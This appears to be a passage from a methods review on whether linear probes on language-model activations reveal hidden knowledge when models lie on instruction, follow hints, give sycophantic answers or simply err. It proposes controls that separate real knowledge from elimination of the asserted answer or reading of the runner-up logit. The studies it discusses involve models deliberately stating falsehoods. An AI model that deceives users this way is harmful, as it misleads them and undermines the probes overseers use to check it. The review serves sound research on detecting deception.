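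A probe that follows the model's answer would produce the same numbers. Without a hint, the models were right on roughly 60% of the questions, far above the 25% at which following the model's answer and eliminating it would score equally, so training on correct letters favors a probe that follows. The test used questions that the model answered correctly before the hint and incorrectly after it, so a probe that only followed the model's answer would score 100% before and 0% after. The nonlinear probe's failure is inconclusive because that probe was trained on the same ambiguous labels.

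The location of the drop also fits this explanation. Joswin and colleagues report that the hinted letter overtakes the correct one at layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, close to where Jayabahu's ally-trained probe reversed in the same model. At about that depth, the activations probably start to represent mainly what the model is going to say.

One of their own examples makes complete erasure doubtful. They asked Gemma to reason step by step about a diabetic patient's urine values, with and without a physician's hint. The model derived the same correct values both times, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted them. The hint didn't stop the model from working out the answer, at least on this question.

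To test for erasure, a researcher could train new probes on the hinted prompts. The probes could reach 33% accuracy by ruling out the hinted letter and guessing among the rest, so they would have to beat that to show that the model still carries the right answer. If they didn't, the case for erasure would be much stronger.

### Probes that predict the lie

Other studies of lying models use probes whose labels don't include the correct answer. The probes in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, for example, predict only whether the model will output "True" or "False". The paper claims that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the output under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts, and concludes that the factual signal survives when the model lies. But the study trained a separate probe for each kind of prompt, so the probes may not share one boundary.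 A shared boundary would undermine the conclusion, because a boundary that predicts the output under every instruction tracks the model's answer, which is usually the opposite of the truth when the model obeys an instruction to lie.

The models varied widely in how often they obeyed the instruction to lie. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama-3.1-8B judged only 10% of simple affirmative statements correctly, so reversing its output would give the truth 90% of the time. Mistral-7B was still right on 92% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that all the models readily followed the instruction.

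The study's other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the features under deceptive and truthful prompts differed most between layers 10 and 16, while truthful and neutral prompts gave similar features throughout. These comparisons average over the whole dataset, with true and false statements together, so they show that the deceptive prompt changes the activations but not whether the model still distinguishes true statements from false ones. Some of the change may be a response to the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt.

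*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a linear probe could almost perfectly distinguish the activations of a model fine-tuned on wrong answers from those of an honestly trained one. But in a control, a probe did equally well, with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, at distinguishing two fine-tuned versions whose training data had nothing to do with honesty. Fine-tuning leaves traces that a probe can detect whether or not the model keeps the correct answer. The paper warns against reading its main result as evidence of suppressed knowledge.

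A more relevant test is whether probes trained on the truth of statements still track it when the model has been told to lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tried this with Llama-3.3-70B. In one test, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a false statement follows the request and a true one goes against it. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but they did poorly on this test and on sycophantic lies, where a probe for what the user expects and a probe for what is true would give different results.

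A probe trained on all of these domains together did well on each, as Jayabahu's mixed-trained probe did. But training on lies loses the protection that honest trials provide, because the probe can then learn to treat the model's answer differently in each context, if the activations contain the right combination of answer and context.

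## When a model is simply mistaken, does a probe know more than the output scores?

When a model lies on command, nearly all its answers are wrong, so a probe can learn to rule out whichever answer the model gives. Ordinary mistakes are mixed in with correct answers. Elimination can explain a probe's success on these mistakes only if the researcher trained the probe on wrong-answer trials, or if the activations also encode when the model is likely to be wrong.

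Even a probe that does better than elimination may have found only the model's runner-up, which the output scores also show.

### Ruling out only the doubtful answers

Suppose the activations contain a warning signal that is on for a share t of the model's errors and a share f of its correct answers. A probe could follow the model when the signal is off, and rule out the asserted option and guess when it is on. If the model is right on a share q of trials and its errors are uniform, the probe's accuracy is

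t/(k − 1) on wrong-answer trials

q(1 − f) + (1 − q) × t/(k − 1) on all trials

Suppose a model is right on 70% of four-option questions, and a signal flags 80% of its errors and 5% of its correct answers. A probe that keeps the model's unflagged answers and replaces each flagged one with a random pick from the other three options would be right on 26.7% of the model's errors and 74.5% of all questions. It would beat the model by 4.5 percentage points without any information about which of those three options is correct.

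The signal has to be fairly reliable for this to work. Eliminating beats following only where the model is right less than 1/k of the time, so with four options more than three-quarters of the flagged answers must be wrong. In the example, 87% are. A perfect signal would give an overall accuracy of

q + (1 − q)/(k − 1)

which is 80% here. With uniform errors, a probe that scores higher than this must have some information about the correct option itself.

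A linear probe would struggle to do even this well. As with two options, it can't combine the warning signal with the asserted option unless the activations already combine them. If it must also match the model's answer on unflagged trials, it can do no better than predict one fixed option whenever the signal is on, which is correct for only a quarter of the flagged errors.

Activations contain some information about when a model is wrong, but the output scores contain much of it too. In the experiments with eight listed noun–action pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues built an error detector from the probe's confidence, counting it as negative when the probe and the model disagreed. Averaged over 16 models, the detector's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). It was only 0.025 higher than that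 of predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its output probabilities, and the interval included zero (−0.025 to 0.078).

### The runner-up

In the planets example, the model gave Earth 67.5% of the probability and Jupiter 27.4%. Suppose these probabilities are well calibrated, so that options given 27.4% are correct 27.4% of the time. Once we learn that Earth is wrong, the chance that Jupiter is correct becomes

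0.274 / (1 − 0.675) = 84%

Picking the runner-up on such questions would therefore do far better than the elimination baseline of 33%, using nothing but the output.

A linear probe can't pick whichever logit is second-highest. If it treats all options alike, its scores rank them in the model's order or in reverse. But it can add a different constant to each option. If the model tends to choose B, a probe could subtract 1 from the logit for B, Earth, lowering it from 14.0 to 13.0 and leaving Jupiter on top at 13.1. The probe then corrects the mistake by removing a bias, using information about Jupiter that was already in the logits.

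In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, and measured how often their errors were near misses. A near miss is a question that a model gets wrong in its own words but right as multiple choice, in at least three of four option orders. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of the errors in the three larger models, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random guessing would produce about 5%, so the small model's near misses may be mostly luck.

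Rana then tested whether near misses differ from other errors before the options appear, using two rankings of the right answer. The first used activations from the layer where the model's answer first becomes readable, and ranked the right answer by how close they were to the average activations for that answer. The second ranked it by its output probability. The two rankings distinguished near misses from other errors about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 for the activations and 0.77 to 0.82 for the output, so the activations added little to the output for judging how close the model came. The model's confidence in its reply did worse, at 0.49 to 0.66. Both rankings require knowing the right answer, so neither could correct a mistake on its own.

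Logits other than those for the candidate answers can also carry information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a certain object was in an image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the best layer identified the object's colour 85% of the time. The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", gave 14%, where chance is 12%, and a few dozen of the highest logits gave 84%. Colour isn't the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, so this is only indirect evidence about hidden knowledge. A model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in its final activations, so the full set of logits normally determines those activations completely. A researcher who compares a probe with the logits therefore has to specify which ones, and the useful comparison is with the scores of the candidate answers.

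### A knowledge probe and a prediction probe

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* trains two linear probes on the same activations, taken at the last token of the prompt. The knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learns to predict the option the model chooses. The study uses the layer where the knowledge probe performs best, considering only layers where the prediction probe is more than 85% accurate. The selected layer therefore always encodes the model's choice well.

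The knowledge probe's advantage over the model depended on the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe raised accuracy from 58.8% to 80.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. On the science and mathematics questions of the exam benchmark MMLU, it gained 0.2 points.

The study doesn't report the probe's accuracy on trials the model got wrong, but its other figures give a range for it. On TruthfulQA, Qwen was wrong on 41.2% of trials. The probe's accuracy was 21.3 percentage points higher, so it must have corrected at least 21.3/41.2 = 52% of Qwen's errors. The two disagreed on 38.2% of trials, so the probe's corrections and new errors can't total more than 38.2 points. Since corrections exceed new errors by 21.3 points, they can be at most (38.2 + 21.3)/2 = 29.75 points, or 72% of Qwen's errors.

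The table gives the same calculation for other cases, along with the highest overall accuracy that elimination could reach if the warning signal were perfect and errors were uniform. All the questions have four options except those in BBQ-Age, a test of age stereotypes, which have three.

| Questions and model | Model | Probe | Elimination at best | Probe on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
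| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 52–72% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 76.3% | 71.1% | 45–66% |
| BBQ-Age, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 89.1% | 80.0% | 75–87% |
| GSM8K arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 50.3% | 65.2% | 5–40% |
| MMLU science, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | 65.4% | 76.8% | 1–15% |

Elimination isn't enough to explain the probe's accuracy on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age, because even an elimination probe that detected every model error and kept every correct answer would score lower than the actual probe. On MMLU science, the probe chose the correct answer for at most 15% of the questions the model got wrong. This is worse than blind guessing, so the probe was mostly following the model's answers.

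The probe results on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age are less clear. The correct answer to many BBQ questions is "undetermined" because they don't give enough information. Qwen chose this option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probe chose it 38% to 51%. The study suggests that a preference for definite answers overrides the model's knowledge. But a probe could also do better by detecting which option says "undetermined" and choosing it more often, without detecting whether the question has an answer. TruthfulQA's correct answers may also have a recognisable style. The probes transferred poorly between most datasets, which is easier to explain if each one learned patterns specific to its own dataset.

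The mix of option orders makes a preference for certain letters an unlikely explanation, especially as the study chose the prompt format with the most balanced answers. However, the study didn't train a classifier on the option logits, so we can't tell how much of the 21-point gain was available in the output.

The study also shifts the model's activations so that the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. The method is useful for improving answers but is weak evidence that the model knew them. Shifting the activations toward a probe's choices should improve accuracy whenever those choices are good, whatever they are based on.

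The GSM8K result suggests a different reason for errors. Qwen solved 91.6% of the problems when it could write out its working, but 47.8% when it had to choose an option immediately, and the probe scored only 50.3%. Qwen could evidently solve most of these problems, but a linear probe couldn't find the solutions in its activations before Qwen had worked them out.

### Sums with a wrong digit

Arithmetic is a cleaner test because there is no writing style to learn. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B about 320,000 additions of two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. The model got 1.04% wrong, and in all but one of those 3,329 errors the hundreds digit was wrong. They then assembled 800 sums, about half of which the model had answered incorrectly, and trained probes on the activations at the equals sign, one set to predict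 the hundreds digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct one.

In the last layers, both sets were more than 90% accurate. This held for a linear classifier, a small neural network, and a "circular" probe that reads the digit as an angle.

Since the model got half the sums wrong, a probe that only followed the model's answers would score 50%. A score of 90% means the probe was right on at least 80% of the errors, even if it got every correctly answered sum right. The hundreds digit can be anything from 2 to 9, so ruling out the model's digit and guessing among the rest would be right on only about 14% of the errors.

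But arithmetic errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong digits. If the model's wrong digit is usually one too high, a probe that can detect errors can usually recover the true digit by subtracting one from the flagged answers. Sun and colleagues found that probes could also predict with over 90% accuracy whether the digit was correct, so the error detection this shortcut needs was available. They report which digits were wrong, but not by how much. A table of true digits against asserted digits, for the errors alone, would show how often this shortcut could recover the true digit.

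They did test another shortcut, in which the probe reads the two numbers from the activations and adds them itself. At layer 5, small neural networks could read each digit of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If a probe could do the addition, it should have found the true sum at layer 5 as well. But probes for the true digit became accurate only much deeper in the network.

This makes it unlikely that the probe computed the whole sum. It doesn't rule out that the model partly computed the sum and the probe completed it, or that 560 training examples were too few to learn addition from the way layer 5 represents the numbers. Sun and colleagues are similarly cautious and conclude that the probes probably refine "partial, noisy information" about the result.

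Partial information may also reach the output. If the true sum is 799 and the model writes 8 as the first digit, its logits for 7 and 8 could have been almost equal. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't fully decode the information into its output, but they don't compare the probe with the model's second-ranked digit, so we can't tell whether the information was missing from the logits or present but too weak to rank the correct digit first.

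### One threshold instead of a probe

Villuri and colleagues made this comparison for yes-or-no questions about logic and found that the output scores contained most of the information the probe recovered. They paired each of 600 arguments, built from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas, with a valid conclusion and an invalid one. The invalid conclusion differed by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". They tested the probe only on proof structures absent from its training data.

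Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 items. It was therefore wrong on exactly the 600 invalid ones, and a probe that always answered NO would get all 600 right. This is elimination with two options, and it makes accuracy on the errors useless. The study instead compared AUROCs over the full set, which were 0.964 for the probe and 0.887 for the model's own margin,

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero, so the margin can rank the items this well and still produce the same answer every time. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5. The margins are in the right order, but both are positive, so the model accepts both conclusions. On average, the margins were 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none was negative. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

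This is about as much as one threshold could achieve. The average margins of valid and invalid items were 1.72 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each group. If both groups follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ(1.72/√2) = 0.89

accuracy at the best threshold = Φ(1.72/2) = 81%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both agree with the measured values.

Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, rotating through all 30. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well. The median method requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, but not which ones.

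Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved to 0.01 standard deviations from zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have mostly corrected the model's bias towards YES. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8% on the original prompts.

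The pattern also held across five models and 90 combinations of wording, answer labels and option order. Accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. How well the margin ranked the items varied much less than accuracy did.

An earlier paper, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), compared probes with models' own probabilities for factual statements. In many cases, the probes were more accurate because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they had a larger share of confident, correct ones. In some cases, the probe and the output did better on different inputs, so combining them improved accuracy further.

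### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the margin with a probe:

| Case | Margin's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

The 0.6B model's logic answers are mainly miscalibrated, with a smaller concealed part that accounts for the probe's additional 0.076. Only concealed answers are hidden knowledge, meaning knowledge that the output scores don't reveal. "Absent" is a slightly too strong name, since a linear probe can miss information that a more complex probe would find.

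A maze task gave an example of the case where the knowledge is absent. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another maze, so the proposed position alone gave no clue. The 0.6B model again always answered YES. For routes of four to six steps, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to the chance level of 0.5.

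For routes of two or three steps, they were 0.587 and 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic task, even though the model was worse at mazes. So a margin that captures most of the information on one task may miss much of it on another.

One result doesn't fit any of the three cases. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. This means the ranking was almost completely reversed, which can be fixed by reversing the answers but not by changing the threshold. An output-only baseline must therefore be able to learn the margin's direction as well as its threshold.

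### Does the probe's advantage disappear in larger models?

On the logic task, the gap between probe and margin shrank sharply with size:

| Model | Accuracy, answering YES or NO | Margin's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

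Villuri and colleagues conclude that concealment shrinks as models get larger but doesn't disappear. This is right in absolute terms, but part of the decline arises because AUROC can't exceed 1. With the margin's AUROC at 0.980, even a perfect probe could add only 0.020.

Another way to compare the models is to count the pairs of one valid and one invalid item that each score ranks in the wrong order. At 0.6B, the margin gets 11.3% of pairs wrong and the probe 3.6%, a reduction of about two-thirds. At 8B, the figures are 2.0% and 1.1%, a reduction of almost half, though the interval for the gap extends almost to zero. The larger models make few of these errors, but a probe may still correct a good share of them.

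The 4B model answered 82 of the 1,200 items wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). A probe that only followed the model's answers would have been right on none of them. But the probe was right on 95.0% of all items and the model on 93.2%, so the probe must also have been wrong on about 30 items that the model got right. A user who replaced the model's answers with the probe's would therefore gain about 22 correct answers overall.

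A new threshold didn't help this model, so the probe's gain must have another source. The activations may record the answer more clearly than the margin does. The probe may also be exploiting the plausibility of the conclusion as a sentence, which it could do even when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises. The maze task avoids this problem, but they report its results only for the two smallest models.

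### Logits that determine an answer the model never gives

Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example that reduces the threshold problem to its simplest form. The correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The final activations R contain it exactly, so R = Z. The model's logits for the two classes are

S = (0, Z − 2)

The logits are 0 and −2 when Z is 0, and 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The first logit is always higher, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R gives the correct answer in every one of these cases. But Z can also be determined from the second logit, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model has knowledge missing from its output scores.

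In terms of uncertainty, where H(Z | X) is the number of bits needed to identify Z after seeing X, the model's answer leaves 1 bit and both the activations and the logits leave 0. In general,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | answer)

because the model computes the logits from the activations and the answer from the logits. Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures the whole distance from the first term to the last. Information that the activations hold and the candidate logits have lost accounts only for the difference between the first two terms,

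I(Z;R|S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

In the example, this is zero.

To estimate the difference in a real model, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one linear classifier on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its logits for 25 candidate actions, using the task with six noun–action pairs. They used different prompt wordings for training, choosing settings and testing.

They compared the classifiers by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct action. Lower loss is better, and a negative difference in the table means the logits did better.

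| Training step | Model's errors | Logit loss minus activation loss (95% interval) | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 (−2.053 to −1.564) | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 (−0.179 to 0.162) | 14.0% | 18.1% |

At the end of training, the activations and the output scores did not differ detectably on the model's errors. On all 250 test trials, the activations were ahead by 0.096, but the interval for that difference (−0.051 to 0.238) also includes zero.

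This test is weak because neither classifier clearly beat the present-set baseline of 16.7%. The probe in the study's main experiments, however, was right on 82.7% of the late errors.

The small training set is probably part of the reason. There were only 20 examples of each action, or 500 in total, and this model's final activations have 2,048 dimensions. A classifier trained on them has enough weights to fit accidental patterns that disappear when the prompt is reworded. The classifier trained on 25 logits has far fewer weights, which gives it an advantage regardless of how much information the logits contain. At step 1,000, where the classifier trained on activations had a much higher loss, overfitting is almost certainly the explanation, since the activations determine the logits and so can't contain less information.

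The comparison also uses the final layer's activations, whereas the more successful probe used whichever layer worked best. By the end of training, probe accuracy was 32 points higher at the best layer than at the final one. A later layer may have lost the information about the correct action or put it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Comparing the final activations with the logits wouldn't reveal either change.

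The correct action had the second-highest score in only 43 of these 193 late errors (22%), about what you would get by picking at random among the five other listed actions. This doesn't establish how much information the logits contain about the correct action, because a classifier can use the whole pattern of scores, as in the example with Z.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found the model's second choice more useful when six models had to track a variable through Python programs whose text didn't contain the correct value. When the models were wrong, probes recovered the correct value at a rate well above the present-set baseline, and that value was the model's second choice 29% to 41% of the time. The probe didn't beat the logits in any of the six models.

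## Which controls separate hidden knowledge from elimination?

A probe that identifies the correct option on questions the model got wrong may have ruled out the model's answer, picked up the option with the second-highest logit, or relied on a cue in the wording. No single control excludes all three explanations. The table lists seven controls in the order a researcher would run them. The first three need only saved activations and outputs, the next three need new prompts, and the last changes the activations while the model runs.

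| Control | Excludes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score wrong-answer trials separately | Following the model's answer | Elimination |
| 2. Fit output-only baselines, on the asserted option and then on all option logits | Elimination, then the runner-up | Cues in the wording |
| 3. Shuffle activations among trials with the same asserted option | Elimination, even with patterned errors | The runner-up, cues in the wording |
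| 4. Randomise the asserted wrong option, the letters and the order | Patterns in the errors, letter preferences | Plain elimination |
| 5. Use four or more options with matched distractors | Options that are easy to dismiss | Partial knowledge |
| 6. Train on honest contexts, test on lying ones | Elimination | A copy of the answer in the prompt |
| 7. Intervene on the decoded direction | A direction with no influence on the output | Information that came from the answer key |

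### The first three controls on invented data

Suppose a model answers 5,000 four-option questions and gets 60% right, with its errors spread evenly across the wrong options. A researcher fits probes on half of the questions and tests them on the other half, where the model got 1,500 right and 1,000 wrong.

One probe, fitted on wrong-answer trials, learned only to rule out the option the model asserted and guess among the rest. The other probe reads real knowledge, a trace of the correct option in the activations. The trace is accurate on 60% of questions, regardless of what the model asserts, and otherwise points to one of the other three options at random.

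| Test result | Eliminating probe | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,500 trials | 13% | 60% |
| Right-answer trials | 0% | 60% |
| Wrong-answer trials | 33% | 60% |
| Wrong-answer trials, baseline from the asserted option | 33% | 33% |
| Wrong-answer trials, baseline from all four logits | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong-answer trials, activations shuffled | 33% | 29% |

The first step is to score the probes only on trials the model answers wrong. Over all trials, the knowledge probe, the model and any probe that copies the model's answer are each right 60% of the time. On wrong-answer trials, a copying probe would score zero, but the knowledge probe still scores 60%, so its accuracy there must have another source. The eliminating probe also passes this test, scoring 33% where blind guessing gives 25%.

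Reporting accuracy on right-answer trials is also useful, because a probe that only eliminates the asserted option gets none of them right. But a score of zero doesn't prove that the probe found no knowledge, because training only on wrong-answer trials favors ruling out the asserted option, even in a probe that also reads a real trace of knowledge.

In step 2, the researcher fits the baseline that predicts the correct option from the asserted option alone. It scores 33% on the test half, which fully accounts for the eliminating probe's accuracy. The knowledge probe scores 27 points higher, or about 18 standard errors.

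A classifier trained on the four logits does better, at 40%, because the runner-up is right more often than the other two options. The knowledge probe is still more accurate, at 60%. If the two make independent errors, the probe alone is right on 360 of the 1,000 questions and the logit classifier alone on 160, a difference of nearly nine standard errors. If the logit classifier had also reached 60%, the model's output would have contained just as much information about the answer, and the probe would have revealed no hidden knowledge.

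One control uses two test questions on which the model wrongly asserts B. The correct option is C on the first and D on the second. The researcher gives the probe the activations from the second question but scores its choice against C. An eliminating probe still rules out B, and is right as often as it was with the first question's own activations. A knowledge probe will probably choose D, which is scored as wrong.

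The researcher does this for all 1,000 trials, always swapping activations between questions with the same asserted option. The expected score is

shuffled accuracy = the sum, over a and t, of P(A = a) × P(T = t | A = a) × P(probe names t | A = a)

If a probe uses only the asserted option, its choice is unrelated to the correct option once the asserted option is fixed, so shuffling doesn't change its score beyond chance variation. This holds for any pattern of errors, uniform or not. After shuffling, the knowledge probe falls from 600 correct answers to about 289. The count would vary across shuffles with a standard deviation of about 14, so chance can't explain the drop.

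The relevant measure is how far the knowledge probe's score drops after shuffling; the shuffled score itself is not the baseline to beat. The probe scores 29% after shuffling, rather than 33%, because it sometimes selects the asserted option. The drop can reveal even a trace of knowledge too weak to beat the elimination baseline. If the trace were accurate on only 30% of questions, shuffling would lower the probe's score from 30% to about 26%.

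A drop in accuracy after the shuffle doesn't rule out a probe that always names the model's second choice. Such a probe would also fall, from 40% to 33%, because trials with the same asserted option can have different second choices. The researcher can therefore repeat the shuffle among trials that share both the asserted option and the second choice. The second-choice probe then stays at 40%, while the knowledge probe again falls to 29%. This control splits the trials into twelve groups of about 83 each, so it needs a fairly large data set.

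Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a similar control for a different confound. They saved two models' activations during step-by-step reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained a probe to predict which insertions would produce the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning produced it more often, so the probe could have been detecting position. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes. The average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B, so position explained little of the original probes' performance.

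Retraining on shuffled labels, as they did, measures how much a probe of that type could learn from the grouping variable. Reusing the fitted probe, as in the invented example, tests what that probe relied on. No published study of hidden knowledge seems to have shuffled by asserted option with either method.

### Why ordinary shuffled labels miss elimination

Researchers have used random labels as a control for probes for years. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used them to test whether a probe might be memorising its training data. It gave every word a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn this "control task" only by memorising words. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden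 layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. The paper calls this difference selectivity.

The result is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes, but the control doesn't carry over easily to exam questions. Belinkov notes that it suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is less clear. If every question occurs only once, memorising random labels won't help a probe on held-out questions, so almost any probe will look selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control even for words. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one fixed tag, and the best strategy is pure memorisation, which isn't true of any real linguistic task.

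On wrong-answer trials, the asserted option is never correct. If a researcher shuffles the labels across all these trials, the new label matches the asserted option a quarter of the time. The accuracy of a probe that only eliminates that option then falls from 33% to 25%, and the eight-point drop looks like knowledge. Shuffling only among trials with the same asserted option prevents this drop.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* shows how little a shuffled-label control can exclude. Its probes separated models fine-tuned on right answers from models fine-tuned on wrong ones. They passed the control, falling to chance (AUROC 0.495 to 0.500) when the labels were shuffled. But probes could also detect fine-tuning on unrelated data almost perfectly, which the control did not reveal.

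### Could another model's activations do as well?

A probe that outperforms the logits may still be detecting features of the question rather than anything the model has worked out about it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that mixes easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. "Correct" and "before the cutoff" are then nearly the same label, so a probe for correctness may only detect that a question mentions 2025. The paper adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong. It also trains a baseline on prompt features alone, such as year, domain, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's margin over that baseline as evidence of information inside the model.

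A stronger baseline uses the activations of a different language model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used those of another model of similar size. Over the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Much of the signal in the factual questions came from familiar topics. When the prompt contained only a question's names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance.

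The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could use the peer's success as a stand-in for the model's own. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions that exactly one model got right. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better than its peer's for every model and dataset, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. On mathematical questions, they still had no advantage.

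The probes were not retrained on these disagreements because a retrained probe could have used elimination. When exactly one of the two models is right, a probe could detect whether the peer would be right and infer the opposite for the target.

Even without retraining, the selection probably exaggerates the advantage. A probe on the peer's activations has learned to use signs of the peer's success to predict the target's success, and on these questions those signs always lead to the wrong prediction. Some of the 5% advantage may therefore come from the selection lowering the peer probe's accuracy. This drop would still require the peer's activations to contain information about the peer's own success, so the finding that models have some private information holds, but the size of the effect is less certain.

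The same comparison can be made with probes that predict the correct option. If a probe on another model's activations does equally well on questions the target answers incorrectly, the result isn't evidence of anything specific to the target. It also doesn't show that the target lacks the knowledge, because both models may have it.

Used this way, the control does not account for elimination, because a peer that has read only the question has no direct record of what the target answered. A probe on the target's activations can rule out that answer and score 33%, while a probe on a peer with no knowledge of the correct answer scores 25%. A researcher could mistake the gap for private knowledge. Researchers can fix this by giving the peer's probe the target's asserted option as an extra input.

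### Subtracting the obvious explanations

Another approach is to remove a known influence from the probe's scores. In residualisation, the researcher predicts each score from the suspected influence by linear regression and keeps only the remainder:

residual score = score − (b₀ + b₁ × answer log-probability + b₂ × answer length)

Lu used this control on wrong answers that a model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected. The main measure was how much better one direction ranked answers by the model's own judgement than a second direction ranked them by correctness. When the directions were transferred between mathematics and film trivia, all eight differences stayed positive after residualising, ranging from 0.180 to 0.751. When they were transferred to two multiple-choice benchmarks, 15 of 16 differences stayed positive. Adding a separate constant for each answer letter also left 15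 of 16 positive, and the exception was −0.030, with an interval that included zero.

So the probability and length of the answers don't explain why these directions track endorsement. Controlling for them strengthens the finding, but the finding is a problem for correctness probes, because a probe can pass this control and still detect whether the model endorses an answer instead of whether the answer is right.

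Controlling for the option letter and for one answer's log-probability would not catch elimination. A constant for the letter B removes a general preference for or against B, but a probe that uses elimination scores B lower only when the model asserts it. Removing that effect requires a regression term for whether the option is the one the model asserted. The regression should also include all the option logits, since one answer's log-probability doesn't show which option came second.

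### Randomising the lie and matching the options

Steps 4 and 5 change the questions. When a model chooses its own wrong answers, they may follow a pattern, such as always asserting the next letter, so the researcher has to estimate the elimination baseline. The researcher can avoid this by drawing a wrong option at random for each question and instructing the model to assert it. If the model always follows the instruction, the baseline is exactly one third.

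When a researcher dictates the lie, a model can obey without knowing anything about the subject, so its lies are no longer evidence of knowledge and only the probe's accuracy is. Researchers can't use this control to study ordinary mistakes, because an answer they dictate isn't a mistake.

Randomisation is a stronger test when each question is run three times, once for each wrong option. A probe that reads a stable trace of the correct answer should identify it in all three runs. A probe that works by elimination, selecting at random from the remaining three options in each run, would do so on 1/27 of questions, or 3.7%.

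An elimination strategy could score much higher than 3.7% if it broke ties in a fixed way. For example, if it names option A whenever the model hasn't asserted A, it is right in all three runs on every question whose answer is A, which is a quarter of the data set. Permuting the option letters and order separately for each run brings the figure back to 3.7%.

Researchers have to permute the answer options before the model reads the prompt, because relabelling the saved results would not change the activations or any letter preference encoded in them.

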